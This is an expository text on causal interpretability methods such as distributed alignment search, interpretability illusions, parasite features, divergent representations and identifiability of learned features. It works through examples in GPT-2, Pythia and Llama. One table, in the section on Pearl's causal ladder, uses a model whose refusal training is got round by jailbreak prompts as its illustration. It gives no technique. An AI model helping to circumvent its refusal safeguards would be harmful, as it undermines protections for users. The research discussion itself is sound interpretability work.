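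The best evidence for limiting featurizers to linear maps comes from the networks trained on a known algorithm, where orthogonal featurizers distinguished the true algorithm from its rival and reversible ones didn't. But the researchers had built the algorithm's variables into blocks of neurons, so the encoding was linear by design. In other networks, linear encoding remains an assumption. A match found with a linear featurizer can still be spurious. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports such matches in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

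The onion experiments suggest a different way to limit the featurizer. A researcher can specify a code, linear or not, and allow only featurizers that read and write that code. The hypothesis being tested then covers both the encoding and the algorithm, so a failed swap is evidence against the combination.

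## Do linear features rule out spurious matches?

Restricting the featurizer to rotations rules out lookup tables, but it still allows some false matches. Suppose a hidden vector has two neurons, $h = (g, n)$. The first encodes the gender of a sentence's subject, negative for "the man" and positive for "the woman", and no later layer uses it. The second encodes grammatical number, and the network outputs a plural verb if $n > 0$ and a singular verb otherwise. A false algorithm could instead use gender to choose the verb, so that male subjects take "is" and female subjects take "are".

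The base sentence is about a man, with $h = (-2, -1)$, and the source is about a woman, with $h = (2, -1)$. After we swap gender, the false algorithm predicts a plural verb.

| What is swapped | $h$ after the swap | Network's verb |
|---|---|---|
| nothing, or $n$ | (−2, −1) | singular |
| $g$, or both neurons | (2, −1) | singular |
| the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1) | plural |

The two vectors differ by 4 in $g$ and are equal in $n$. Swapping along the diagonal adds 2 to each neuron, which raises $n$ from −1 to 1. The learned direction combines a coordinate that distinguishes the inputs with one that drives the output, although the network never connects them.

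This works only if gender separates the inputs widely enough. If $g$ were 1 and −1, the swap would give $(0, 0)$, exactly on the boundary, and the verb would stay singular. Swapping more rotated coordinates wouldn't help, because a DAS swap can carry at most half of a difference along one direction over to a perpendicular direction. (The matrix $RR^{\top}$ in the DAS swap equals $\tfrac12(I + S)$, where $S$ preserves lengths. The identity $I$ carries nothing from $g$ to $n$, and $S$ can carry at most the whole difference, so half is the limit.)

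### A direction in GPT-2 that few would expect

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call such matches interpretability illusions. They construct them by adding two perpendicular directions. One, called disconnected, distinguishes the inputs but can't affect the output. The other, called dormant, could affect the output but has nearly the same value on every input.

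They looked for an illusion in an MLP, the part of a transformer layer that applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately and adds weighted sums of the results to the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, an MLP has 3,072 neurons and the residual stream has 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the MLP's hidden vector have no effect on anything later. These dimensions form the null space of the output weights, and the perpendicular dimensions form the row space.

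The task was indirect object identification, where the model has to name the recipient instead of repeating the giver's name. Wang and colleagues had found that attention heads, which move information between token positions, write a signal to the residual stream in layers 7 and 8. The signal indicates whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers read it. The layer 8 MLP is between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

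Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction for this signal in the MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They tested both on sentences with new names, objects and templates:

| What is swapped | Logit gap closed | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's whole vector | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 47% | 4% |
| Only its row-space part | 14% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 124% | 55% |
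| DAS direction in the residual stream | 141% | 75% |
| Only its row-space part | 128% | 63% |

The middle column shows how much of the difference between the two names' logits the swap removes, and a value above 100% means that the network now prefers the other name on average. Copying the MLP's whole vector achieves nothing, yet a single direction inside it closes nearly half the gap. Most of that effect depends on the null-space part, which can't influence the output by itself. In the residual stream, removing the corresponding part costs little. (No dimension there is strictly unused, so the researchers treated whatever three of the reading heads ignore as the null space.)

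They also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is their most convincing result, since random weights can't have learned anything about name order. They expect such directions in most MLPs between two communicating parts of a network. Some direction in the MLP can always push the residual stream the desired way, and the null space will usually contain some information about whatever the residual stream already encodes.

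The MLP might instead contain two useful subspaces whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues can't strictly rule this out, but they find near-perfect cancellation in so many layers implausible. They recommend running DAS on the residual stream, because every update at a token position has to pass through it.

### Is a part in the null space a bad sign?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They start from a three-neuron network that Makelov and colleagues had used as an illustration. On input $x$, its hidden vector is $(x, 0, x)$ and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$, so the third neuron carries the signal. But swapping the component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also changes the output to the source's value, by combining the disconnected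 first neuron with the dormant second.

Wu and colleagues apply the row-space test to the third neuron, which both sides consider genuine. Its row-space part is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. They calculate that, with $x = 1$ on the base and $x = 5$ on the source, swapping along this part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test seems to reject the one direction it should accept.

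That calculation uses the row-space part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues swap the subspace this part spans, so they first rescale the part to length 1. This makes the change five times as large and the output exactly 5, so the third neuron passes. Rescaling therefore removes the shortfall, contrary to the claim in a footnote of the reply that it would make the shortfall bigger.

After rescaling, the illusory direction also passes the test, so the test still can't distinguish it from the genuine one in this network. The example is too small, because the network outputs a single number. Its row space therefore has only one dimension, and both directions have the same component in that space after rescaling.

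The reply also argues, independently of this example, that inputs vary a hidden vector along the directions the earlier layers write to, and nothing forces those directions to avoid the null space of the next weight matrix. A direction that follows this natural variation will therefore usually have a component in the null space, even if it really carries the variable. That is a good reason not to reject a match just because it has such a component, but it doesn't explain why random MLP weights work as well as trained ones.

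The two groups also disagree about whether DAS found anything in the MLP. Wu and colleagues got nearly the same scores, with an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find the variable, and point out that lowering a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would close half the logit gap without changing any answer. In the GPT-2 task, however, the gap averages about 3.5, so closing 47% of it multiplies the odds of the other name by roughly 5. Makelov and colleagues add that networks often spread a signal over several components, so that no single one would change the answer. Still, requiring a high IIA would have ruled out the MLP direction.

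Makelov and colleagues did report reliably changing the model's answer in a second experiment, on facts. In GPT2-XL, they trained a direction that makes "The Eiffel Tower is in" continue with "Rome", but they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues fairly object that the direction may not work for any other pair, and that the matched algorithm merely returns the source's answer. The exchange left open whether a linear map could produce a spurious match with a high IIA on new pairs.

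### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues drop the requirement that one of the two directions lie in a null space. They define the ingredients for a variable that is either true or false:

- A discriminative direction is a unit vector $\psi_D$ with a threshold $\delta_D$. The product $\psi_D \cdot h$ is above $\delta_D$ on every input where the variable is true, and below $-\delta_D$ on every input where it is false.
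- A steering direction is a unit vector $\psi_S$ with a threshold $\delta_S$. Whenever $\psi_S \cdot h$ is above $\delta_S$, the network gives the output that the algorithm assigns to "true", and whenever it is below $-\delta_S$, the output for "false".

A parasite feature is a learned feature that makes the network seem to follow the algorithm by combining these two directions, even though the directions are causally independent in the network. In the opening example, $\psi_D$ is the gender axis and $\psi_S$ is the number axis.

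Their main theorem concerns invertible matrices. A swap of one coordinate has the form

$$h' = h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,w, \qquad r \cdot w = 1$$

where $r$ is the direction from which the featurizer reads the feature and $w$ is the direction in which it writes the change. A rotation forces $r$ and $w$ to be the same, but an invertible matrix doesn't.

This works in the case where the rotation failed, with $g$ equal to 1 or −1. Let the features be $g$ and $n - g$. The base $(-1, -1)$ has feature values $(-1, 0)$, and the source $(1, -1)$ has $(1, -2)$. Copying the first feature from the source into the base gives $(1, 0)$, which converts back to $g = 1$ and $n = 1$, so the verb is plural. The featurizer reads only gender but writes to both neurons, with $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Choosing $w = (1, 3)$ would triple the change in $n$.

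The push must not be so strong that it also reacts to irrelevant variation. Suppose $g$ lies between 1.8 and 2.2 for women and between −2.2 and −1.8 for men, $n$ is always −1, and $w = (1, \lambda)$. Changing from a man to a woman raises $g$ by at least 3.6, which makes the verb plural if $\lambda$ is above 0.28. Swapping between two women changes $g$ by at most 0.4, which leaves the verb alone if $\lambda$ is below 2.5. Any value in between works. The general condition is that such a range exists:

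$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}} > \frac{\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_S}{2\,\delta_D}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ is the largest difference along $\psi_D$ between inputs with the same value of the variable. $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the smallest distance along $\psi_S$ from a natural hidden vector to a steering threshold, and $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the largest absolute natural value along $\psi_S$. The two directions also must not lie on the same line, but they can be perpendicular and concern unrelated concepts.

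A second theorem covers rotations. Because a rotation can't amplify the push, it requires $\delta_D > \varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_S$, along with a limit on the variation within each class. In the two-neuron example, $|g|$ must exceed 1. (The printed proof subtracts the steering direction from the discriminative one, which moves the vector to the wrong side of the threshold. Adding them, as in the example, makes the argument work.)

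Both proofs also assume, although the theorems don't list it, that the network agrees with the algorithm when nothing is swapped. Swapping between two sentences about women leaves the verb singular, while the false gender algorithm predicts "are". As with the Pythia models that couldn't do their task, running the network without a swap therefore shows that it doesn't follow the algorithm.

The definition uses "causally independent" informally. Sutter and colleagues suggest that it should normally be enough if the concepts are unrelated in the training data and moving along the discriminative direction doesn't shift the boundary set by the steering direction, though they don't consider either condition necessary. Whether a match counts as parasitic therefore depends partly on what else one believes about the network.

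### Gender that controls the verb

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used a rotation followed by an invertible linear map of the first two rotated coordinates, and swapped only the first of the two. They describe this as marginally more expressive than a rotation, which understates the difference. The directions $r$ and $w$ always lie in a common plane, so a rotation can align that plane with the first two coordinates, and the linear map can then set the two directions within it. For swaps of one coordinate, their map can therefore do everything that an invertible matrix can, with about twice as many free parameters as a single DAS direction.

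The first experiment tested the false gender algorithm in Pythia-1B, with 400 sentence pairs for training and 50 for testing. All subjects were singular, and the swap was at the subject's last token. The new map made plural verbs much more likely across many layers. A plain rotation also had some effect, though a less consistent one.

In Qwen2-1.5B, the new map at its best layer multiplied the odds of the target verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 medium, both maps multiplied the odds by about 12, so restricting the featurizer to rotations gave no protection there. These changes in odds don't show how often the preferred verb changed.

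A similar test in Llama-3.1-8B used short reviews, such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". The map learned to use the topic (food or entertainment) to control whether the model rated the sentiment as positive or negative. On words not seen in training, the map multiplied the odds of the target rating by 37 on average.

These examples show that suitable directions are easy to find, but they could hardly mislead a researcher, because no one would propose that gender controls verb number or that topic controls sentiment.

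### A carry that can also subtract three

The carry in two-digit addition is a more realistic case, because Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of the sums right and a carry is a sensible hypothesis. DAS had found only a weak match in the MIB benchmark. Sutter and colleagues trained both maps on 34,400 pairs, swapping one coordinate at the last token, and tested them on 1,000 new pairs. The rotation failed again, but the new map reliably produced the predicted answers, particularly at layer 20.

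By the usual standard, this is a successful match. To show that such a match is weak evidence, they kept the inputs and the layer but changed the target so that swapping the carry had to change the answer by $n$ instead of 10. With $n = 3$, removing the carry from 27+64 should change the answer from 91 to 88, not 81. They tried every $n$ from 1 to 9, and accuracy was at least 96.6% each time.

Nothing about the carry in addition would make it worth 3, so the map must be connecting a direction that indicates whether the sum carries to whichever direction shifts the answer by the requested amount. This control works like the arbitrary-label tasks in *CausalGym*. It shows that the method would have reported success on the carry whether or not Llama uses that direction for carrying, but not that the match for 10 is false.

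Sutter and colleagues therefore examined the plane defined by the two learned coordinates. They moved randomly chosen prompts to points all over this plane and recorded how the output changed. For the carry, natural prompts with and without a carry form two separate groups along one diagonal, both in a region where the output doesn't change. The regions where the answer rises or falls by 10 lie off to the sides, along the other diagonal. The plane for gender and verb number has the same structure.

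If the plane contained a carry that Llama uses, moving a sum without a carry to where the sums with a carry lie should raise its answer by 10, but the answer doesn't change. Swapping one of the two coordinates works, but swapping both has no effect, as with the two neurons in the opening example. A researcher can run this check without drawing a landscape. The check isn't decisive in general, because a larger swap can also fail by copying a second variable that should have been left unchanged. This is less likely with a plane than with a whole hidden vector.

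As a control, the researchers fitted the same kind of map to real subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B. Singular and plural prompts each lie in the region that produces the matching verb form. The discriminative and steering directions can therefore coincide, so this kind of map does not always create the perpendicular pattern.

They also removed the plane from Llama's hidden vector at layer 20 and let the model continue. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing ten random planes left it at 99.12% on average, plus or minus 0.13. If 0.13 is a standard deviation, the learned plane matters slightly more than a random one, but removing it makes Llama get only about three more sums wrong in a thousand. If Llama got the carry only from this plane, many more sums should have failed.

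Sutter and colleagues caution that language models can compensate for removed parts, so a small drop doesn't prove that the plane normally goes unused. They couldn't run the corresponding test for gender because Pythia doesn't make verbs agree with gender.

The arbitrary targets, the landscape and the ablation are together strong evidence that the carry match is spurious. The argument can't rely on the concepts being unrelated, as it did for gender and number, because a carry does determine the tens digit. The evidence also doesn't show that Llama lacks a carry variable, since the model could still represent one non-linearly, as Sutter and colleagues note.

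### Hidden vectors that no input produces

A swap can create a hidden vector that no input produces, as it did in the two-neuron equality network. Spurious matches are one consequence of this more general problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows how easily it happens. Suppose the natural vectors fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Repeated swaps of individual coordinates eventually produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

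The same effect also appeared in language models. Sets of hidden vectors produced by adding the average difference between two classes, by SAE reconstruction, and by Boundless DAS were each further from natural vectors than two samples of natural vectors were from each other.

Some of this divergence is harmless. A change in the null space of the next weight matrix doesn't affect that matrix's output. If later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, it doesn't matter that a swap pairs an unusually small positive value with the rest of the vector. But harm also depends on the claim, since a change that doesn't affect the final output may still invalidate a claim about the layers in between.

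In harmful cases, the swap activates a hidden pathway. The paper constructs a network with three hidden units, which answers "A" if any unit is active and "B" otherwise. The third unit computes

$$u_3 = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The natural vectors for A are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and those for B are $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. $u_3$ is zero on all four. The average difference between A and B is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adding it to the first B vector gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The network now answers "A", as intended, but only because $u_3$ has risen to 0.5. The two units that produce this answer on natural inputs are inactive. An experimenter who looked only at the answer would conclude that the intervention had reproduced the network's normal way of recognising A.

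Such a change can also go undetected until the context changes. The paper adds a third answer, "C", to the same network, along with a number supplied by the context. After the intervention, the network still answers "A" if that number is below 0.75. If the number is between 0.75 and 1, the network answers "C", which it wouldn't do on a natural input in the same context. Testing every possible context isn't feasible, so the researchers recommend reporting how far swapped vectors diverge and testing each intervention in several contexts.

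Their proposed remedy adds a penalty to the DAS loss. For each swap, they take natural inputs on which the algorithm's variables already have the values that the swap should produce, and average their hidden vectors to get a target $h^*$. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon\left(\tfrac12\|h' - h^*\|^2 - \tfrac12\cos(h', h^*)\right)$$

which rewards the right answer while keeping the swapped vector $h'$ close to natural ones. They tested it on the price-range task from the original Boundless DAS experiments. A small $\epsilon$ reduced the divergence without lowering IIA.

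In a small artificial task, the researchers trained the rotation using just a version of the penalty, applied only to the coordinates that stand for variables. The divergence fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA stayed above 99%. Rotations trained this way also transferred better to classes not used in training, though the evidence for this comes only from artificial data. The researchers acknowledge that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee that no hidden pathway is active.

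Measuring divergence alone could miss a parasite feature. In the opening example, the swap produces $(0, 1)$. No sentence has $g = 0$, but later layers do not use $g$, and $n = 1$ is an ordinary value for a plural subject. Sutter and colleagues also point out that a steering direction may be active on other natural inputs, so the swapped vector can fall among the activations that natural inputs produce.

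The penalty could do better here because it compares the swapped vector with specific inputs. After the gender swap, the relevant natural inputs are sentences about one woman, so $h^* = (2, -1)$. The network produces a singular verb from that vector, but the false algorithm requires a plural one. Training therefore can't satisfy both parts of the loss, which would reveal that the match is false.

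### Are fixed features safer?

With the neurons as features, the two-neuron example has no match. None of the four possible sets of neurons makes the verb plural, and a mask can't create the diagonal. DAS finds the false match because it can choose the direction by its effect on the output. A method that fixes its features without using the output can find such a match only if a suitable direction is already among those features.

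That can happen by accident. Suppose that $g$ is 2 or −2 and $n$ is 1.8 or −1.8, that both values of each are equally common, and that women are the subject of 65% of the plural sentences and 35% of the singular ones. PCA then places its first axis at about 35 degrees to the gender axis. Swapping along that axis from a singular sentence about a woman into a singular one about a man raises $n$ by 1.89, from −1.8 to 0.09, and the verb becomes plural. A modest correlation in the data produces the parasitic direction without any training on outputs, but only because the two neurons vary by similar amounts.

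Sutter and colleagues speculate that an SAE could likewise merge a discriminative and a steering direction into one feature. They compare this to feature absorption, a known fault in which one SAE feature takes over part of another's role. An SAE swap has the form this requires, because the encoder reads a feature along one direction and the decoder writes it along another, like $r$ and $w$ above. If women were more often the subject of plural sentences in the training text, a feature for "woman" might also write a slight plural signal.

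We have less reason to expect a large effect from an SAE than from a map trained on the output. The decoder is trained to reconstruct natural vectors, and amplifying a small gender difference until the verb changes would not improve the reconstruction. But a mask trained on the algorithm's predictions selects from tens of thousands of features, so it could combine many small effects of this kind. The controls for a learned rotation apply here too. For example, training a mask on an arbitrary target, such as changing the answer by 3, would show how much it can achieve with features unrelated to the hypothesis.

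## When several matches succeed, or none does, what follows?

Even after a researcher has ruled out parasite features and other spurious matches, several matches may still pass every test. They can differ in the algorithm, the correspondence or the feature space. Different algorithms give rival accounts of how the network works, but two correspondences or two feature spaces may be equally correct. If a match fails, its low score doesn't show which of these three parts is wrong.

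### Counting every match in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. They wrote down two algorithms that compute XOR from simpler logic gates, tried every way of assigning the intermediate gates to sets of neurons, and kept the assignments with an IIA of 100%. They found 159 such assignments, not counting those subsumed by others, and each algorithm had some.

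The features here were plain neurons, so the result doesn't depend on a featurizer flexible enough to match almost any algorithm. A likelier cause is that the task allows few tests. Two bits give only four inputs, and so 16 pairs of base and source for swapping one gate. (The researchers added noise to the inputs, but noise doesn't change the right answers.)

They repeated the search on networks with hidden layers of two to five neurons, this time generating the candidate algorithms automatically. Among networks with at least one match, the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700 as the layers grew. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Larger layers have more places to put a gate, but the number of inputs stays at four. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of matches, up to four gates, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons.

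Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in where they place the same algorithm in the network, which seems too strict. If one layer computes a gate and the next passes the value on, swapping that value at either layer has the same effect, and both correspondences are correct. The total of 159 mixes such harmless cases with real disagreements about the algorithm.

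They also tried the reverse order, starting with a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when everything else is removed. The XOR network had 85 perfect circuits. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, which gives about 45,500 explanations in total. This count includes every reading in which each neuron's values fit some gate applied to the neurons that feed it, an easier test than interchange interventions, which were not used here.

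The researchers think preferring the simplest explanation wouldn't settle the matter, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm. They suggest either requiring a justification for whatever an explanation leaves out, or accepting several explanations if they are equally useful for predicting and controlling the network. Accepting several correspondences poses little difficulty, but accepting several algorithms is harder because they may predict different behaviour in untested cases.

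### Dictionaries that disagree

The feature space can vary too, even when the network and data stay the same. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) cites work by Leask and colleagues and by Bricken and colleagues in which SAEs of different sizes learned different features. A small SAE may have one feature for a concept where a larger SAE has several narrower ones.

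The training loss can produce this by itself. Suppose the hidden vectors for three breeds of dog are $e + 0.3u_1$, $e + 0.3u_2$ and $e + 0.3u_3$, where $e$ and the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors. An SAE could represent them in several ways:

| Columns in the dictionary | Squared error | Total activity |
|---|---|---|
| One, shared by all breeds | 0.06 | 1.01 |
| One for dogs and one for each breed's difference | 0 | 1.30 |
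| One for each breed | 0 | 1.04 |

An SAE with room for only one of these columns learns "dog". Even with room for four, its loss is lowest with one column per breed, because the sparsity penalty grows with total activity. The larger SAE therefore has no feature for dogs in general. Matching the variable "is a dog" would take one feature in the small SAE and three in the large one.

The type of SAE matters as well as its size. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, four types of SAE with the same number of features recovered very different shares of the true directions from the same vectors.

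DAS leaves less undetermined, but it determines only a subspace, so comparing two of its results coordinate by coordinate is meaningless. Feucht and colleagues used principal angles to compare the subspaces they had learned for different tasks. If the columns of $A$ form an orthonormal basis for one subspace and those of $B$ form one for the other, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of $A^{\top}B$. The average cosine is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other, regardless of which coordinates each run learned.

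### When do the data determine the features?

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data, together with stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. Often the data only narrow it down to a set of equivalent values. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability researchers should say what that set is. They cite proofs that hidden variables can't be recovered from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

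Pairs of inputs that differ in a few concepts can supply the missing structure. Sparse shift autoencoders learn from the differences between the paired inputs' vectors, and under their assumptions they recover the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. Each feature follows a single concept, but training doesn't reveal which concept it is or what its units are.

The two-neuron network with $h_1 = a + b$ and $h_2 = a - b$ shows why pairs help. Changing only $a$ from 1 to −1 shifts the hidden vector by $(-2, -2)$, and changing only $b$ shifts it by $(-2, 2)$. These shifts lie along the two diagonals, which are the axes the later layers use and which PCA can miss. But if $a$ and $b$ always change together, every shift is a multiple of $(-4, 0)$, and no method could use these pairs to separate the two variables. Joshi and colleagues likewise point out that if every pair changes both sentiment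 and topic, the learned feature will follow the combination.

### Do learned blocks keep their causal meaning?

Some identifiability results recover blocks of coordinates rather than single coordinates. They determine each block but not the coordinates within it, much as DAS does. Zaghw and colleagues examine whether a high-level variable matched to such a block keeps its meaning when the coordinates change.

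They start from a strong assumption, that the blocks are known and the algorithm is already an exact constructive abstraction, with one block for each high-level variable. Both models are deterministic, and every intervention sets whole blocks. Now suppose an invertible function $T$ re-expresses all the coordinates. Their theorem is that $T$ preserves every constructive abstraction built on these blocks exactly when

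$$T = \sigma \circ D$$

where $D$ changes each block separately and invertibly, and $\sigma$ only reorders coordinates. The researcher also has to update the correspondence, so that each variable follows its block to the new position.

In their example of a coordinate change that fails, two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each stand for their own variable. The new coordinates are $y_1$, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise, and $y_2 = x_2$. To set $x_1$ to 0, an experimenter now has to make $y_1$ match $y_2$, so the right value for $y_1$ is 0 on some inputs and 1 on others. Recovering $x_1$ also takes both new coordinates, so the two variables no longer have separate blocks.

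The guarantee covers all abstractions on the given blocks at once, but a change that mixes blocks may still preserve a particular abstraction. Suppose a variable records only whether the bits $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ. Flipping both whenever $x_3$, a bit in another block, is 1 mixes the blocks but doesn't change that variable.

This is reassuring for DAS, because rotating the coordinates inside a learned subspace is one of the permitted changes, so two runs that find the same subspaces support the same match. The theorem doesn't show that two runs will find the same subspaces. It also doesn't cover two SAEs of different sizes, because $T$ has to map a set of coordinates onto another set of the same kind, and an SAE isn't exactly invertible.

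Zaghw and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with two pairs of factors, $(s_1, u_1)$ and $(s_2, u_2)$. The high-level variables were $s_1$ and $s_2$. Each observation was the sum of two non-linear functions, one for each pair. They trained autoencoders built to match this structure, with one two-dimensional block for each pair. One autoencoder served as the reference. Of ten others, only four reconstructed the data well enough to keep.

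The researchers used labelled examples to find which block held which variable, then fitted maps between corresponding blocks of different autoencoders. They changed $s_1$ or $s_2$ by editing a block in the reference autoencoder and transferred the edit to the other four. The normalised squared error against the correct observation was 0.009 to 0.012, only 0.002 to 0.004 above those autoencoders' ordinary reconstruction error. Blocks can therefore keep their meaning across separately trained models, at least when the architecture fits the data. Even then, training may fail to recover the blocks, as it did in the six discarded autoencoders.

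A block can also hold more information than its variable. Setting $s_1 = 2$ does not determine $u_1$, so the researchers chose the block value closest to the current one. The same choice would arise with BERT's entailment subspace, which held two words, because many pairs of words would count as "entails". An interchange intervention avoids the choice by copying the block's value from a source input.

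### Which claims does each experiment support?

Joshi and colleagues sort evidence by Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates observed associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactual claims about what would have happened in one specific case. They illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests unless someone gets round its training with a "jailbreak" prompt:

| What the researcher finds | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
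|---|---|---|
| A hidden vector predicts refusal | Refusal can be decoded at this layer | The model represents or computes refusal there |
| Changing the vector changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
| For one jailbroken prompt, a certain change would have caused a refusal | The change would have worked in that run | The change would work on other prompts |

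By this standard, training an SAE gives only associational evidence. It shows that one sparse set of features reconstructs the vectors, but other sets may do so too. A label that predicts when a feature is active is also only associational evidence.

A high IIA is interventional evidence that these swaps had the predicted effects on the tested pairs. To conclude that "this subspace is the carry", a researcher would also have to rule out other subspaces and other algorithms that predict the same effects. There can be many of these, as the XOR network shows.

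Some claims in the counterfactual row are easy to check in a neural network, although Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. An experimenter can rerun a deterministic network on the same prompt with a specified change and observe its effect on that run, which is impossible with a patient or an economy. Showing that the result holds for other prompts is harder.

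### Which part of a failed match is wrong?

A low IIA may mean that the site, the features or the hypothesis is wrong, and changing one at a time helps to identify which. If swapping the whole vector doesn't change the output on any pair of inputs, later layers use nothing there that varies between inputs, so the site is wrong. If DAS succeeds where sets of neurons fail, the neurons were the wrong features. If trying other sites and other features doesn't help, the hypothesis may be wrong, although a poorly trained featurizer would give the same result.

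A hypothesis can also be right for some inputs and wrong for others. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* studies this in GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10. It uses seven simple causal models, each with one intermediate variable: one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three. DAS searched for each variable in a 256-dimensional subspace of a layer's residual stream, taken over all token positions.

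The models for the individual numbers matched well up to layer 4, but by layer 11 only the model for the total did. In between, every model except the one for the total matched only partly, and the model for the sum of the first two numbers matched better than those for the other two sums. The model for the total scored perfectly at every layer, but this doesn't show how GPT-2 adds, because that model's only variable is the answer.

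The researchers therefore let different inputs have different causal models. They ran swaps between all pairs of the 1,000 inputs and, for each model, collected the largest group of inputs they could find in which swaps reached a chosen IIA threshold. They assigned the largest of these groups to its model, removed those inputs, and repeated the search on the rest. They assigned any remaining inputs to the uninformative model. The share of inputs with an informative model measures how strong the combined hypothesis is.

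Another test of combining models used expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", of which the format allows 64. One algorithm evaluates the part in parentheses first, and the other first uses De Morgan's laws to move the outer "not" inside. When the required IIA at layer 10 was 100%, single models covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When the required IIA was 80%, single models already covered all inputs, so combining them added nothing.

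Some of this gain is automatic, because a combination starts with the group of its best single model and then only adds inputs. The procedure also scores swaps only within a group. If two groups contain 50% and 25% of the inputs, they cover 75% of the inputs, but only about 31% of all base and source pairs have both inputs in the same group. The combined model would be more convincing if some simple property of an input predicted its group, because the groups could then be tested on new inputs.

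### Sorting inputs by whether the match holds

The bucketing method of Li and colleagues adds such a test. It has four steps:

1. Keep only inputs that the network gets right.
2. Find a candidate match, for example with DAS.
3. Link two inputs if swaps between them give the predicted answer in both directions, and look for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. This group is a bucket.
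4. Train a classifier to predict the bucket of new inputs, from labelled properties or from SAE features.

In a task of computing (A and B) or C, the partial match for the final answer worked mainly on inputs where "A and B" was false. The remaining inputs, where "A and B" was true, suggested it as a missing variable. DAS then found a nearly perfect match for "A and B" at another site and a partial match at an earlier layer. Sorting the inputs by this partial match separated those with A false from the rest. The researchers had started with only the answer and recovered all the steps of the algorithm, so they could reject the equivalent formula (A or C) and (B or C).

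This is a favourable case, since they had designed the task and knew which variables to look for. Swaps also worked within the second bucket, but they could hardly have failed there, because the answer is always true when "A and B" is true, so the algorithm never predicts that a swap will change it.

The same problem affects their test on facts about cities. They trained a subspace for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B using MDAS, the version of DAS that also tries to isolate attributes. On new pairs, the subspace reached an IIA of only 14.3%, and 10% of pairs were linked. Sorting produced groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, with an IIA of about 98% within each language. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few large language clusters, but a subspace with no effect at all would produce the same groups, because swapping the language between two English-speaking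 cities should change nothing.

Their third task is more informative. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answers a question about one of them. The hypothesis is that the model finds the statement's position in the list, then uses that position to retrieve the answer. Swapping the whole vector at the last token in layer 15 should therefore make the model answer from the statement at another position. Swaps succeeded in both directions for only 24% of pairs, although the model answered more than 98% of the questions correctly.

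The bucket that worked mainly contained questions about the first three statements and the last one. Most swaps in this bucket should change the answer, because they move the question from one position to another, so success is evidence that the model uses position for these statements. For the middle six, the model must also rely on something else. Earlier work had already found this pattern by examining each position separately, so this case is more a check on the method than a new discovery.

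Swaps worked 90% of the time on new inputs selected by a classifier that used only position in the list, and 98% of the time on those selected by one that used SAE features. Some of that difference could come from selecting fewer inputs, but the boundary may also depend on more than position.

### A good score for an incomplete algorithm

A hypothesis can need changing even when its IIA is high. Feucht and colleagues first tested a simple hypothesis about how Llama answers "what month is six months after August?" The hypothesis has three variables: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. At the best sites in layer 18, IIA was between 85% and 99% for months, weekdays and hours.

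That model is compatible with at least two algorithms. Llama might move six places round a circle of twelve months, a natural guess because earlier work had found such circles in language models. Or it might add 8 and 6 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. Both algorithms predict the same result for every swap of the three variables, but their intermediate values differ. When the answer is March, the sum is 3 for some questions and 15 for others, while the position on the circle would be the same for all of them.

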